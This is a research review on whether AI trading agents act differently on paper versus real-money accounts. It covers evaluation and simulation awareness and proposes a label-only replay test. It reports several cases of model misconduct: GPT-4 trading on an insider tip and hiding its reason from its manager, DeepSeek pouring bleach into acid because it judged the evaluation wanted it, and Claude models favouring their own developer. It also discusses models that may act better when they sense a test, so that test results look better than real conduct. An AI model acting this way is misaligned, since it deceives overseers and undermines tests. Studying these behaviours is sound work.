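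The images seem to have affected the models through the memories the models wrote down, because the images no longer had a reliable effect once Zheng controlled for how positive those memories were. A word such as "paper" in an account summary does not ask the agent to recall anything, so its effect could be much weaker. But many trading agents write out their reasoning before they place an order, and a remark there about risking someone's savings might act as the memories did. The GPT-5 models were less sensitive to the images than older models, which also suggests a smaller effect in current agents.

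Zheng also gave copies of GPT-4o mini further training. A copy trained on fictional positive financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for a copy trained on negative news. Restaurant reviews had a smaller effect in the same direction, with 51% for positive reviews and 42% for negative ones, so habits from training unrelated to investing can evidently alter investment choices. An agent trained in a simulator could also acquire such habits, but this experiment does not show whether they would differ between paper and live accounts.

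### How much the instructions decide

Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market gives some idea of when a label is likely to matter. Each agent received a short description of a strategy, such as following price trends or trading against popular opinion. In one version, the share price started at $56, twice the value implied by its dividends, and ordinary investors, optimists and market makers traded for 15 rounds. The agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money, and Lopez-Lira concluded that they do not care about money unless told to.

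Sticking to the strategy through losses doesn't show that the agents were indifferent to money. An employee told to run a trend-following fund might do the same and still care about the losses. The agents may have given the balance some weight but the instruction more.

A label probably affects an agent's behavior most when the owner's instructions leave decisions to the agent. An agent told to buy a fixed quantity whenever the price crosses a certain level has little to decide. If it is told to "grow the account sensibly" instead, it has to decide what is sensible, and its answer may depend on whether the account is labeled as real.

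In one version, Zheng told the models to base the investment only on the probability they had stated, but their choices still departed widely from what those probabilities implied. An owner therefore cannot assume that a paper agent will trade exactly as it would with real money just because it is told to.

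## Whether models notice a simulation and act differently in it

An agent can also judge whether an account is real from details that weren't meant to tell it. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents weigh honesty and confidentiality against finishing a task, an agent treated its environment as simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call. But it never treated the people or the data as invented for it. A paper account that replays old prices could give a trading agent the same clue if the time jumps from one turn to the next.

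Simulation awareness is a model's belief or suspicion that its surroundings are not real, and evaluation awareness is its belief or suspicion that someone is testing its behaviour. A model can have one without the other. An agent with a paper account may believe that the account is for practice and that nobody is watching, while an agent with real money may suspect that its owner is grading every trade.

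### Why the two can pull in opposite directions

A model may act more recklessly if it thinks its environment is simulated, and more carefully if it thinks someone is judging it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that simulation awareness could therefore make a test overestimate misconduct, while evaluation awareness could make it underestimate misconduct.

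Paper trading can trigger both. The money is simulated, and the owner is usually running the trial to decide whether the agent is good enough for real money. In this invented example, an agent raises its leverage by one when the money seems simulated and lowers it by one when someone seems to be judging it:

| | No sign of a test | Someone seems to be judging |
|---|---|---|
| Money seems real | 3 | 2 |
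| Money seems simulated | 4 | 3 |

A paper trial that looks like a test gives a leverage of three, the same as live trading without any sign of a test. The owner sees no gap only because the visibly simulated account raises leverage by one and the signs of a test happen to lower it by the same amount. If the owner removes those signs but leaves the account visibly simulated, leverage rises to four and the trial predicts live trading less well.

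### Reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search it for signs that a model suspects it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute did this for eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. In a majority of runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub, a code-sharing site, were simulated.

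A model can consider that it might be in a simulation without believing it. Every model except GPT-6 Astra stated that the services were real more often than it stated that they were simulated, and both statements often appeared at different points in the same run. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%.

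The exercises were tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it mentioned a test of alignment in 45% of its answers.

Either Mythos 5 often suspected a test without writing it down, or the question itself prompted the idea. Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to try to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time for all six models studied, compared with 50% for guessing.

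An owner may see even less than the researchers do, because developers often release only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts on one task, but in only 2.6% of the summaries.

Reasoning that mentions a simulation can also mislead. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) warns that Astra may have cited the simulation to justify behaviour that had another cause. A trading agent might likewise write "this is only a paper account" before a large trade it would have made anyway.

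Asking a model whether it is in a test has problems too. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), much of models' apparent ability to tell tests from real use depends on the format of the prompt. Neutrally rewording the prompts broke this ability in 13 of 36 models. A trading agent's answer to "Is this account real?" could similarly depend on the layout of the account summary.

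### Telling a model that it is in a test

Neither method can show that awareness changes behaviour. To show that, a researcher has to change only what the model is told.

Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend in which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The user still asked for the most accurate estimate.

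The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so about half of its estimates should have fallen on each side. Let p be the share that fell on the side of the good cause, averaged over prompts in which a high estimate helped and prompts in which a low one did. The researchers then defined

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

which is 0 if the bet has no influence and 1 if every estimate helps the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which corresponds to 58%.

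The researchers then reran the task on some of the models with an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of a model evaluation and "designed to test your behavior". Bias fell for almost all of these models. It dropped nearly to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning more than half of Gemini's estimates now helped the bad cause. Gemini seems to have overcorrected, so telling a model that it is being tested doesn't necessarily make its answers neutral.

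The added sentence caused the drop, since nothing else changed. A suspicion the model formed by itself might not have the same effect. A sentence about testing behaviour implies that there is a right way to behave, and a model might respond to it much as it would to a request to be careful. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear, seemed to become better at noticing signs of a test. A model that notices a test may therefore be trying to do what it thinks the tester expects.

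### Suspicion and conduct in other tests

Other studies have compared runs in which a model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models household and laboratory tasks with a hidden danger, such as a request to mix two liquids that turn out to be bleach and acid. In some versions the model gave a single answer about what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a robot step by step. Where the reasoning was visible, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of the single-answer episodes and 6% of the step-by-step ones.

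The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all acted unsafely less often in episodes where they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of unsafe action was 24% when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't.

The kind of task could explain part of this correlation. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2% of episodes when it answered a question in chat, but in 80% when it controlled a simulated robot arm. If suspicion is more common in single-answer tasks and those tasks are also safer, episodes with suspicion will look safer even if suspicion has no effect.

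Suppose a model acts unsafely in 10% of 400 single-answer episodes and 60% of 200 step-by-step ones, whether or not it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 30% of the single-answer episodes and 10% of the step-by-step ones. Then 24 of the 140 episodes with suspicion are unsafe (17%), compared with 136 of the other 460 (30%). Suspicion has no effect on the model's behavior in this example, but the gap is about as large as DeepSeek's.

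Suspecting a test can also lead a model to take a dangerous action. In one episode, DeepSeek identified the task in its reasoning as a simulated evaluation and considered that the correct answer might be to refuse. It then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured bleach into acid. Alt found that evaluation awareness did not systematically affect the outcomes.

The same problem arises when a newer model behaves better than an older one. In the cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic's newer models took fewer forbidden actions than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about its evaluation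 environment. It warned that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection.

A larger experiment suggests that other parts of the input can matter more than signs of being watched. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of 11 scenarios, most of them set in offices, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. The models had opportunities to do things that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Because the researchers varied the features independently, they could estimate the effect of each with the equation

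log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where p is the probability of the disapproved action, b is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. The equation works with odds, p/(1 − p), so a feature that doubles the odds raises a probability of 5% to about 10%, and one of 33% to about 50%.

One feature was whether the scenario implied that a human would review the AI's actions, which is close to evaluation awareness. Another was whether the disapproved action would achieve its purpose. This is relevant to simulation awareness because an action in a simulation achieves nothing outside it, though a model can also think an action is futile in a world it believes is real. The largest effects came from other features: a stated goal, a conflict between the AI's goal and people's, warnings against misconduct, and instructions on how independently to act.

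### A simulated shop and a real one

The closest business comparison to paper and live trading comes from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. Its Vending-Bench has a model run a simulated vending-machine business. In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a real shop to run, a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the result. The model was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

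The shop lost money over about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and employees talked it into discounts and free items. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Agents had done better in the simulation, but real money may not have caused the difference. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, attributes it mainly to the customers in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. The real shop had human customers, who created strange situations, while other AI programs played the customers in Vending-Bench. This resembles an execution gap, because the surroundings responded differently to the agent. A model that gives a discount to anyone who asks would also do so with simulated money if the simulated customers asked.

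The real shop was also partly simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the model, and the model's email tool could not send real emails. Anthropic reports that Claude discovered some of the deception, including that it was communicating through Slack, a workplace chat service, rather than by email as its instructions had said. A live trading agent may find similar oddities, such as a tool left over from its paper trial, and suspect that its real account is simulated.

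Models sometimes act as though events in a simulation matter. Petersson described an early Vending-Bench run on *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Andon Labs' founders. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business, but the simulation kept charging $2 a day in rent. The model reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime, and its messages became increasingly urgent when no reply came.

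Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, drove harder bargains. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that it sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup in a simulation. A model told to make a profit might charge the same prices in a real market, so the markup doesn't show that the model acted differently because there were no real victims. To test that, Andon Labs would need to run the same model against the same competitors and change only whether it believed the business was real.

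### An insider tip in a simulated market

The best-known simulation of misconduct by a trading agent dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for an invented company. GPT-4 received an insider tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, although it had been told management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade in its report to its manager. The researchers also varied the pressure on the model and its apparent risk of getting caught.

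Alt cites this study as evidence that models take harmful actions under pressure to perform. The study doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have done the same with real money, because every version of the market was simulated.

A repeat with a current model would be harder to interpret. If the model ignored the tip, it might be more honest than GPT-4, or it might have recognised the situation as a test. A forbidden tip that arrives at a convenient moment is an obvious test of honesty, and the model's training data may include descriptions of this study. The betting task shows that knowing about a test can be enough to change an answer.

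### What carries over to ordinary trades

In most of these experiments, the model could tell which behaviour people would approve of. In ordinary trading, this is rarely clear. No rule determines whether an agent should use leverage of two or four, so an agent that suspects a test has to guess whether the tester wants high returns or prudence. The experiments are good evidence that some models would change their behaviour if a paper account looked like a test, but they don't show whether those models would take more or less risk.

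The betting task is the closest in form to a trading decision, because the answer was a number and any number was allowed. But the estimates were biased because the bet could help a good cause. An agent deciding whether to buy Bitcoin usually has no such cause to help, so there may be no bias for a notice about a test to remove.

Some investments could be an exception. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user considering an investment in a named AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models did not show this bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers did not report trying this question with the added sentence about a test. If that sentence reduced the bias here, as it did in the betting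 task, a paper trial that looked like a test would hide an agent's preference for its own developer.

There is less evidence on simulation awareness. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* calls its effect on behaviour an open question. Most of the work also concerns models that have to guess whether their surroundings are real, whereas many paper accounts are explicitly labelled as using simulated money. An agent that has read such a label may treat the account as an ordinary practice account and trade as usual, or it may take risks that it would not have taken if it had only suspected a simulation.

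Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real surroundings for a simulation. In the cybersecurity study, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a 0.76% rate of simulation awareness that OpenAI reported in its internal use of models. At that rate, a trading agent that took one turn every fifteen minutes would think it was in a simulation about five times a week. The rate for trading agents may be very different, and an agent that briefly doubts its account is real may still place a sensible order. But if it takes more risk when it thinks the money is simulated, a single oversized trade could cost the owner a lot of real money, even if the agent's average leverage hardly changed.

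## What paper and live trials of AI traders have shown

The main trials of AI traders were set up to test which models trade best, or whether they make money at all. A trial can show that agents behave differently with real money only if it includes decisions by agents that believed the money was real and by otherwise similar agents that believed it was paper.

### Alpha Arena

In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid for 17 days. The Chinese models were Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, and the American models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced all six. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Qwen and $10,489 for DeepSeek, and losses of 42% to 59% for the other four. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest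 finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63% rather than 59%, so the losing models' figures are approximate.

It is unclear whether the models knew that the money was real. Nof1 kept their standing instructions private when it described the contest in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The part of the input it published included the number of minutes since the model had started trading, the account's value to the cent, and the exchange's order numbers. These details suggest a real account, but a good simulator could produce them too.

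In one real-money trade, Claude had an account worth $10,259 and bought 0.62 bitcoin at a leverage of 20. The position was worth about $67,000, or six and a half times the account. Claude set a stop, a price at which the harness would close the trade at a loss, and calculated that $997 was at risk. It then left the trade alone for 443 turns until the price reached its target. There was no paper run of the same turns, so it is unknown whether Claude would have bought more with simulated money.

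Nof1's preparations provided more evidence about how models respond to wording than about how they respond to real money. Several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order. Some became indecisive when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Early runs lost so much money to fees that Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades. Models this sensitive to wording might also respond to a label saying whether an account is real or paper, but perhaps because of the label's phrasing rather than the idea of real money.

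A second round, called season 1.5, began in November 2025 and lasted two weeks. Eight models traded in four separate contests, with $10,000 of real money per model in each. Business Standard describes the assets as US technology stocks. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both seasons, describes them as digital tokens that followed the prices of those stocks. One contest had no extra rules, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed each model its rivals' results, and one lifted the cap on leverage.

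The models made a profit in only six of the 32 results, and together they lost about a third of the money. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests, so the other seven models were profitable in only two of their 28 results. Grok did best in the contest where it was shown its rivals' results, gaining about 35% from 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same prompt.

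In the first season, Qwen had made only 43 trades in 17 days. It traded real money both times, so a different market and prompt alone can change the number of trades a day roughly fortyfold. An owner who changed the market or the prompt when going live could easily mistake the effect of that change for an effect of real money.

The four contests ran on the same dates with different instructions, so Nof1 could have tested an account label by adding a fifth contest. It would have needed several accounts per model in each contest, because a difference between single accounts could be due to chance rather than the instructions. Sina notes that Grok may have traded so little because it saw its rivals' results or because of the market. Season 2 had not started when Sina's review appeared, but Nof1 planned to give models web search and more time to think, and to include its own models.

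### Two groups on different terms in Prediction Arena

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the live group traded for 57 days and consisted of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and an early version of Grok 4.20. The paper group traded for only the last three days and consisted of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5. Developers have since released newer versions of these models too.

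On Kalshi, every model lost money in live trading, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Paper trading results ranged from a gain of 1.2% for GPT-5.4 to a loss of 4.1% for GLM-5. Paper trading no longer seems far safer once the returns are divided by the number of days. All ten models could also trade on Polymarket, the other exchange, but Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades there.

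| Exchange and group | Days | Average return | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, live | 57 | −24.0% | −0.42% |
| Kalshi, paper | 3 | −0.7% | −0.25% |
| Polymarket, live | 28 | −1.1% | −0.04% |
| Polymarket, paper | 3 | −0.9% | −0.31% |

The paper group lost less per day than the live group on Kalshi but more on Polymarket. Three days is too short for either difference to mean much. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, then lost 9% of its account in one afternoon five days later and finished the trial down 20%. A three-day trial could have fallen in either the winning or the losing period.

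The markets also affected the returns. Between 71% and 97% of each live model's settled positions on Kalshi were bets on the weather, so the returns depended mainly on how well each model predicted temperatures that winter, which is no easier with simulated money.

Trading frequency comes closer to measuring behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades on Kalshi with real money, or 15.5 a day, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 15.3 a day on paper. GPT-5.2 made 7.9 trades a day with real money, while GPT-5.4 made 1.7 on paper. Gemini 3 Pro made 11.6 a day, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not trade on Kalshi at all. The paper models traded about as often as their live predecessors, or less, even though the simulator never rejected an order for lack of a counterparty. But each comparison involves two different models, and a new version may trade less for reasons unrelated to whether the money is real.

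Zhang and colleagues gave all the models the same prompt, which told them to maximise profit. It is unclear whether anything in the paper group's input revealed that the money was simulated. If nothing did, the two groups may have believed the same thing about their accounts, and the trial would have no behavioural gap to measure.

### Thousands of agents at DX Research Group

On DX Terminal Pro, users put their own ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are highly speculative cryptocurrencies, for 21 days in February and March 2026. All of them used Qwen3-235B, which Alibaba has since superseded. The median vault lost about half its value, and only 16.2% finished in profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, and the contest periodically eliminated the weakest token. Barton and colleagues report no vaults that traded with simulated money,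 so the results cannot show how the agents would have traded with it.

The laboratory's later platform, DXAP, mostly used simulated money, and most of its agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus. At a uniform fee of 5.5 basis points, they lost a combined $217,000, mostly simulated, between 8 June and 26 July 2026.

Agents followed their owners' settings for trading activity more closely on DX Terminal Pro, which used real money, than on the mostly simulated DXAP, but Barton and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, not to the money. On DX Terminal Pro, the setting limited an agent even when the written strategy called for more trades, whereas on DXAP written strategies routinely overrode the same kind of setting. The platforms also differed in their models, markets and harnesses. Agents on DX Terminal Pro could take only one action per turn, while agents on DXAP had ten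 tools and could schedule extra turns for themselves.

### Leverage followed the settings

Owners on DXAP set their agents' risk level on a five-point scale, and each step up went with an increase of 0.425 in leverage. An agent at the highest setting would use about 1.7 more leverage than one at the lowest. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. Because owners chose the settings, part of the 0.425 may reflect other choices that bold owners make, such as writing more aggressive strategies.

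The agents did not reduce their leverage when markets were more volatile. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by how volatile the asset's price had been over the previous day. Typical hourly price movements ranged from 31 basis points in the calmest band to 175 in the most volatile, but median leverage was 5.0 in every band. The rank correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001, which is effectively zero.

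Under its exchange rules, the simulator liquidated 0.7% of positions in the calmest band and 4.3% in the most volatile. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions, and none were liquidated.

If a sixfold increase in price movements left leverage unchanged, one word in an account summary may well leave it unchanged too. But an agent can ignore one kind of information about risk and respond to another. It might also keep its leverage constant while changing other decisions, such as how long to hold a position.

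*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that the software around the model also mattered a great deal in another trial, Agent Market Arena. The trial ran four agent designs, from a simple single agent to one with a memory, each with several models. The design affected behaviour more than the model did, with some designs trading aggressively and others conservatively. The trial was "live" in that prices and news arrived in real time, but Barton and colleagues describe its market as simulated.

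LiveTradeBench had 21 language models manage portfolios of US stocks and Polymarket contracts for 50 days, also at live prices. The models differed in their appetite for risk. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* lists both trials among those that use new market data but do not take the same methods from paper trading to real money. Both trials show that agents differ from one another, but they do not test whether the same agent behaves differently when the money is real.

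### What a comparison of the real and paper fills would need

Barton and colleagues analysed DXAP's paper and live agents together, so their results don't estimate the behavioural gap. Comparing average leverage on the paper fills and the 5,035 real-money fills wouldn't estimate it either, because owners chose which agents to fund. If the account label had no effect but owners funded agents whose risk setting was on average one level below the rest, the live agents' leverage would be about 0.425 lower, and an observer might wrongly conclude that real money had made them careful.

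To deal with this, an analyst would have to match each live agent with paper agents that used the same model, prompt, settings and written strategy and traded the same assets on the same days. The laboratory's records link each trade to the prompt version and settings used for it, so a match is possible in principle. The records would also have to show what information about the account was in each agent's input. Without that, the analyst couldn't attribute a difference between live and paper agents to their beliefs about whether the money was real.

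The analyst should include turns in which the agent didn't trade. If real money makes an agent wait for better opportunities, its trades may look exactly like a paper agent's, except that there are fewer of them. Counting trades per turn would reveal the change.

Leverage and the share of the balance at risk are fairer measures for comparing paper and live trading than dollar amounts, which would mislead because the live trades were much smaller than a typical paper position of about $5,000. Account size can still influence both measures. The first trade after an owner adds real money is particularly useful, because the simulator's easier fills have not yet given the paper and live agents different histories.

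Only six users placed the real trades, so thousands of fills could reflect the habits of those six, and one user with an unusual strategy could shift the average. Outsiders can't make the comparison because the raw records identify users and the laboratory publishes only summaries.

### Agents that switched from paper to live

Tracking the same agents from simulated to real trading removes some of these differences. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* describes how Hygentra, a company that sells AI trading tools, did this with four agents on Hyperliquid. The agents followed different strategies (momentum, reversals, breakouts and trends). They closed 2,144 simulated positions from February to July 2026 and then 483 real ones in the five and a half weeks to 27 August. The company does not name the model behind the agents, and it is unclear whose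 money the real orders used or whether the agents' prompts changed when real trading began.

The market changed at about the same time, with Bitcoin falling 20.4% in June and rising 27.6% in August. A configuration error also prevented the software from closing trades at their stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August, a third of the live period. Losses and holding times from those days are therefore little evidence of what the agents intended. There is even less evidence of how the reversal agent trades live, because it opened its last position on 11 August.

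The stop an agent declares when it opens a position is more informative, because the agent chooses it before the order fills. An agent that sets a wide stop accepts a larger loss on the trade. Hygentra found that declared stops were broadly stable in calm and turbulent months, but it did not report a comparison of paper and live trades. It has published the trade log, so anyone could compare the stops each agent declared before and after 21 July. If they hardly changed, that would be some evidence against a large behavioural gap, although a change in the market could hide such a gap by pushing the stops in the opposite direction.

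### The same model on paper and live at once

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* tested four trading methods on paper and with real money at the same time, from 24 August to 21 September 2026, on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. One method used Qwen to choose trades. The paper cites the technical report for Qwen3, which Alibaba has since superseded. The other three methods, LSTM, XGBoost and TRA, are machine-learning programs that predict returns from price and volume data. They cannot read an account label, so any difference between their paper and live results must have another cause.

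| Method | Paper return | Live return | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.48% | −0.33% | +0.15 |
| XGBoost | +0.34% | −0.79% | −1.13 |
| TRA | −10.82% | −14.74% | −3.92 |
| Qwen | +10.10% | +3.72% | −6.38 |

The three programs did worse with real money by an average of 1.63 points. If execution had cost Qwen the same amount, the rest of its shortfall would be

−6.38 − (−1.63) = −4.75 percentage points

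This is the closest any of these trials comes to estimating the behavioural gap, but the estimate is poor. The three programs only bought coins and later sold them, while Qwen could also bet on falling prices and set its own stops, so it faced different trading costs. The programs' own differences spanned about four points, and there was only one language model to compare with them.

Chance could also explain a gap of this size, because Qwen can answer the same input differently each time and it had only one paper account and one live account. The researchers simulated its trading on recorded prices for the same four weeks, which gave a return of 6.18%. This differed from the paper account's return by 3.92 points, although neither involved real money. Over the whole paper trial, from 4 June to 21 September, the difference was 26.42 points.

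The two accounts probably also had different histories. The paper trial had been running for almost twelve weeks when the live one began, so Qwen may have started the comparison with open positions and past profits in the paper account but neither in the live one. An agent that already holds bitcoin may buy less of it than one with only cash, regardless of whether it treats the money as real.

Execution prices could explain some of the shortfall. Qwen's trades executed at prices that differed from the intended ones by an average of 0.18 in the paper trial and 1.13 in the live one. The table of live results gives these figures in thousandths, but the text gives them as percentages. For the extra difference to cost 6.38 points, Qwen would have had to trade about 67 times its account's value in four weeks if the figures are thousandths, or about seven times if they are percentages. Both calculations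 assume that every price difference hurt the account, but some probably helped it.

Qwen's results contain one possible sign that it traded more cautiously with real money. Its account's largest fall from a peak was 7.3% on paper and 6.1% with real money, and its returns were less volatile in the live account. But LSTM's largest fall shrank by more, from 9.3% to 7.7%, and LSTM could not distinguish real money from paper money. Leverage and position sizes from Qwen's individual turns would be better evidence than returns.

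### What else differed in each trial

The table lists the main differences that could produce or hide a gap between paper and live results, apart from what the agents believed.

| Trial | Money | Same model on paper and live? | Same dates? | Other confounding factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | Nof1's, all real | No paper group | No paper group | One account per model in each contest |
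| Prediction Arena | Real for six models, simulated for four | No | Only the last three days | Guaranteed fills on paper |
| DX Terminal Pro | Users', all real | No paper group | No paper group | High fees; elimination of tokens |
| DXAP | Mostly simulated, some users' real money | Unclear | Unclear | Owners chose which agents to fund; different trade sizes; easier fills on paper |
| Hygentra's four agents | Simulated, then real | Apparently | No | Rising market; disabled stops |
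| *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* | Simulated and real | Yes | Yes | Different account histories; one language model with one account of each kind |
| Agent Market Arena and LiveTradeBench | Apparently simulated | No live group | No live group | Different agent designs or models |

None of these trials makes clear what the agents were told about the money. The team in the forum thread described at the start told its models that they were paper trading, but it had no live group for comparison. For the trials that used both paper and real money, the exact text each agent read is missing. Qwen's 6.38-point shortfall on OKX could come partly from an account label if one account's input included the word "demo", but not if the two inputs differed only in balances and positions.

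## How to test an agent by changing only the account label

To find out whether an account label changes an agent's trades, a team can change the label and keep the rest of the input the same. The cheapest method is paired replay, in which the team shows the agent the same recorded market situation many times under different labels and compares its decisions. No order reaches a market, so differences in how orders fill cannot affect the result.

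Labels can sway a model's judgement even when the material is identical. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade a file of text responses. One model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to several models. Every agent gave higher scores to the responses attributed to more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

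### Running the replay

1. Save complete inputs from an agent in ordinary operation, including its instructions, prices, holdings, stored notes and tool descriptions. Pick turns at random from many days. Include turns on which the agent did nothing and turns on which it already had a position.

2. Remove every other clue about the account, such as "demo" in a web address or a note that the account never pays funding. Make the same removals in every version.

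3. Write several wordings for each of four conditions: "paper", "live", no mention of the kind of account, and a meaningless label such as "account B".

4. Before running anything, write down which measure will be the main result and how to calculate it.

5. Assign the wordings at random and run each version repeatedly, with a fresh session every time. Mix the versions together, so that if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects all of them equally.

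6. Add a null arm, a group of runs with exactly the same input as one of the others. Any difference between these two groups is due to chance.

7. Let the agent use its research tools, and answer its requests from data recorded up to that moment. Intercept the order before it goes anywhere.

8. Compare the decisions within each situation, then average the differences across situations.

For the last step, let L be the average decision in a situation under the "live" label and P the average under "paper". With n situations, the estimated effect of the label is

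D = [(L₁ − P₁) + (L₂ − P₂) + … + (Lₙ − Pₙ)]/n

An agent may take large positions in one situation and none in another. Comparing its behavior under the two labels within each situation removes this variation from the measured differences.

A model can be tested in the same situation under different account labels without remembering the earlier test, provided that each test starts in a fresh session and the harness also resets the model's stored notes. This is an advantage over testing human traders, who would remember the situation. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), an early study of GPT models in economic games, put the same simulated participant through every condition without carry-over from one to the next.

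The account label may affect the research in step 7. An agent that reads "live" may look up more data before it trades, and that data may change its decision. *Bias Cascade* (2026), a paper on simulating social behaviour with language models, warns against holding constant anything the treatment changes, because doing so can block the effect under study. Giving every version the same research results would therefore hide any influence the label has through research.

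### Writing the labels

The wordings should differ as little as possible in length, position and format. These would do for a first test:

| Condition | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | This is a paper trading account. | Orders on this account go to a simulator. |
| Live | This is a live trading account. | Orders on this account go to the exchange. |
| Meaningless | This is trading account B. | Orders on this account carry the code B. |
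| No mention | This is a trading account. | (no sentence) |

The main comparison is between "live" and "paper". Comparing "account B" with no label shows how much a neutral extra detail changes the agent's decisions. Comparing "live" and "paper" separately with "account B" shows which label accounts for a difference between them. If the agent trades the same way under "live" and "account B" but differently under "paper", the "paper" label is what changes its behavior, and real money may have no special influence.

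Each label needs more than one wording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested small open-weight models as self-directed agents in public-service scenarios. In 60% of its runs on one scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction. One rewording of the prompt reduced this to 0%, and another raised it to 100%. The test used only ten runs per version and an old model, but a difference that large could easily be mistaken for the effect of an account label.

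The layout of the input also affects what agents choose. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 valued a ten-token gamble up to 1.46 tokens differently depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time. On the DXAP trading platform, agents saw a list of the three assets that had gained most. Barton and colleagues estimate that this cut-off made agents 1.75 times as likely to pick an asset just inside the list as one just outside it. If a harness trims its input to a fixed length, a long account label could push an asset out of the input and change trades for that reason alone.

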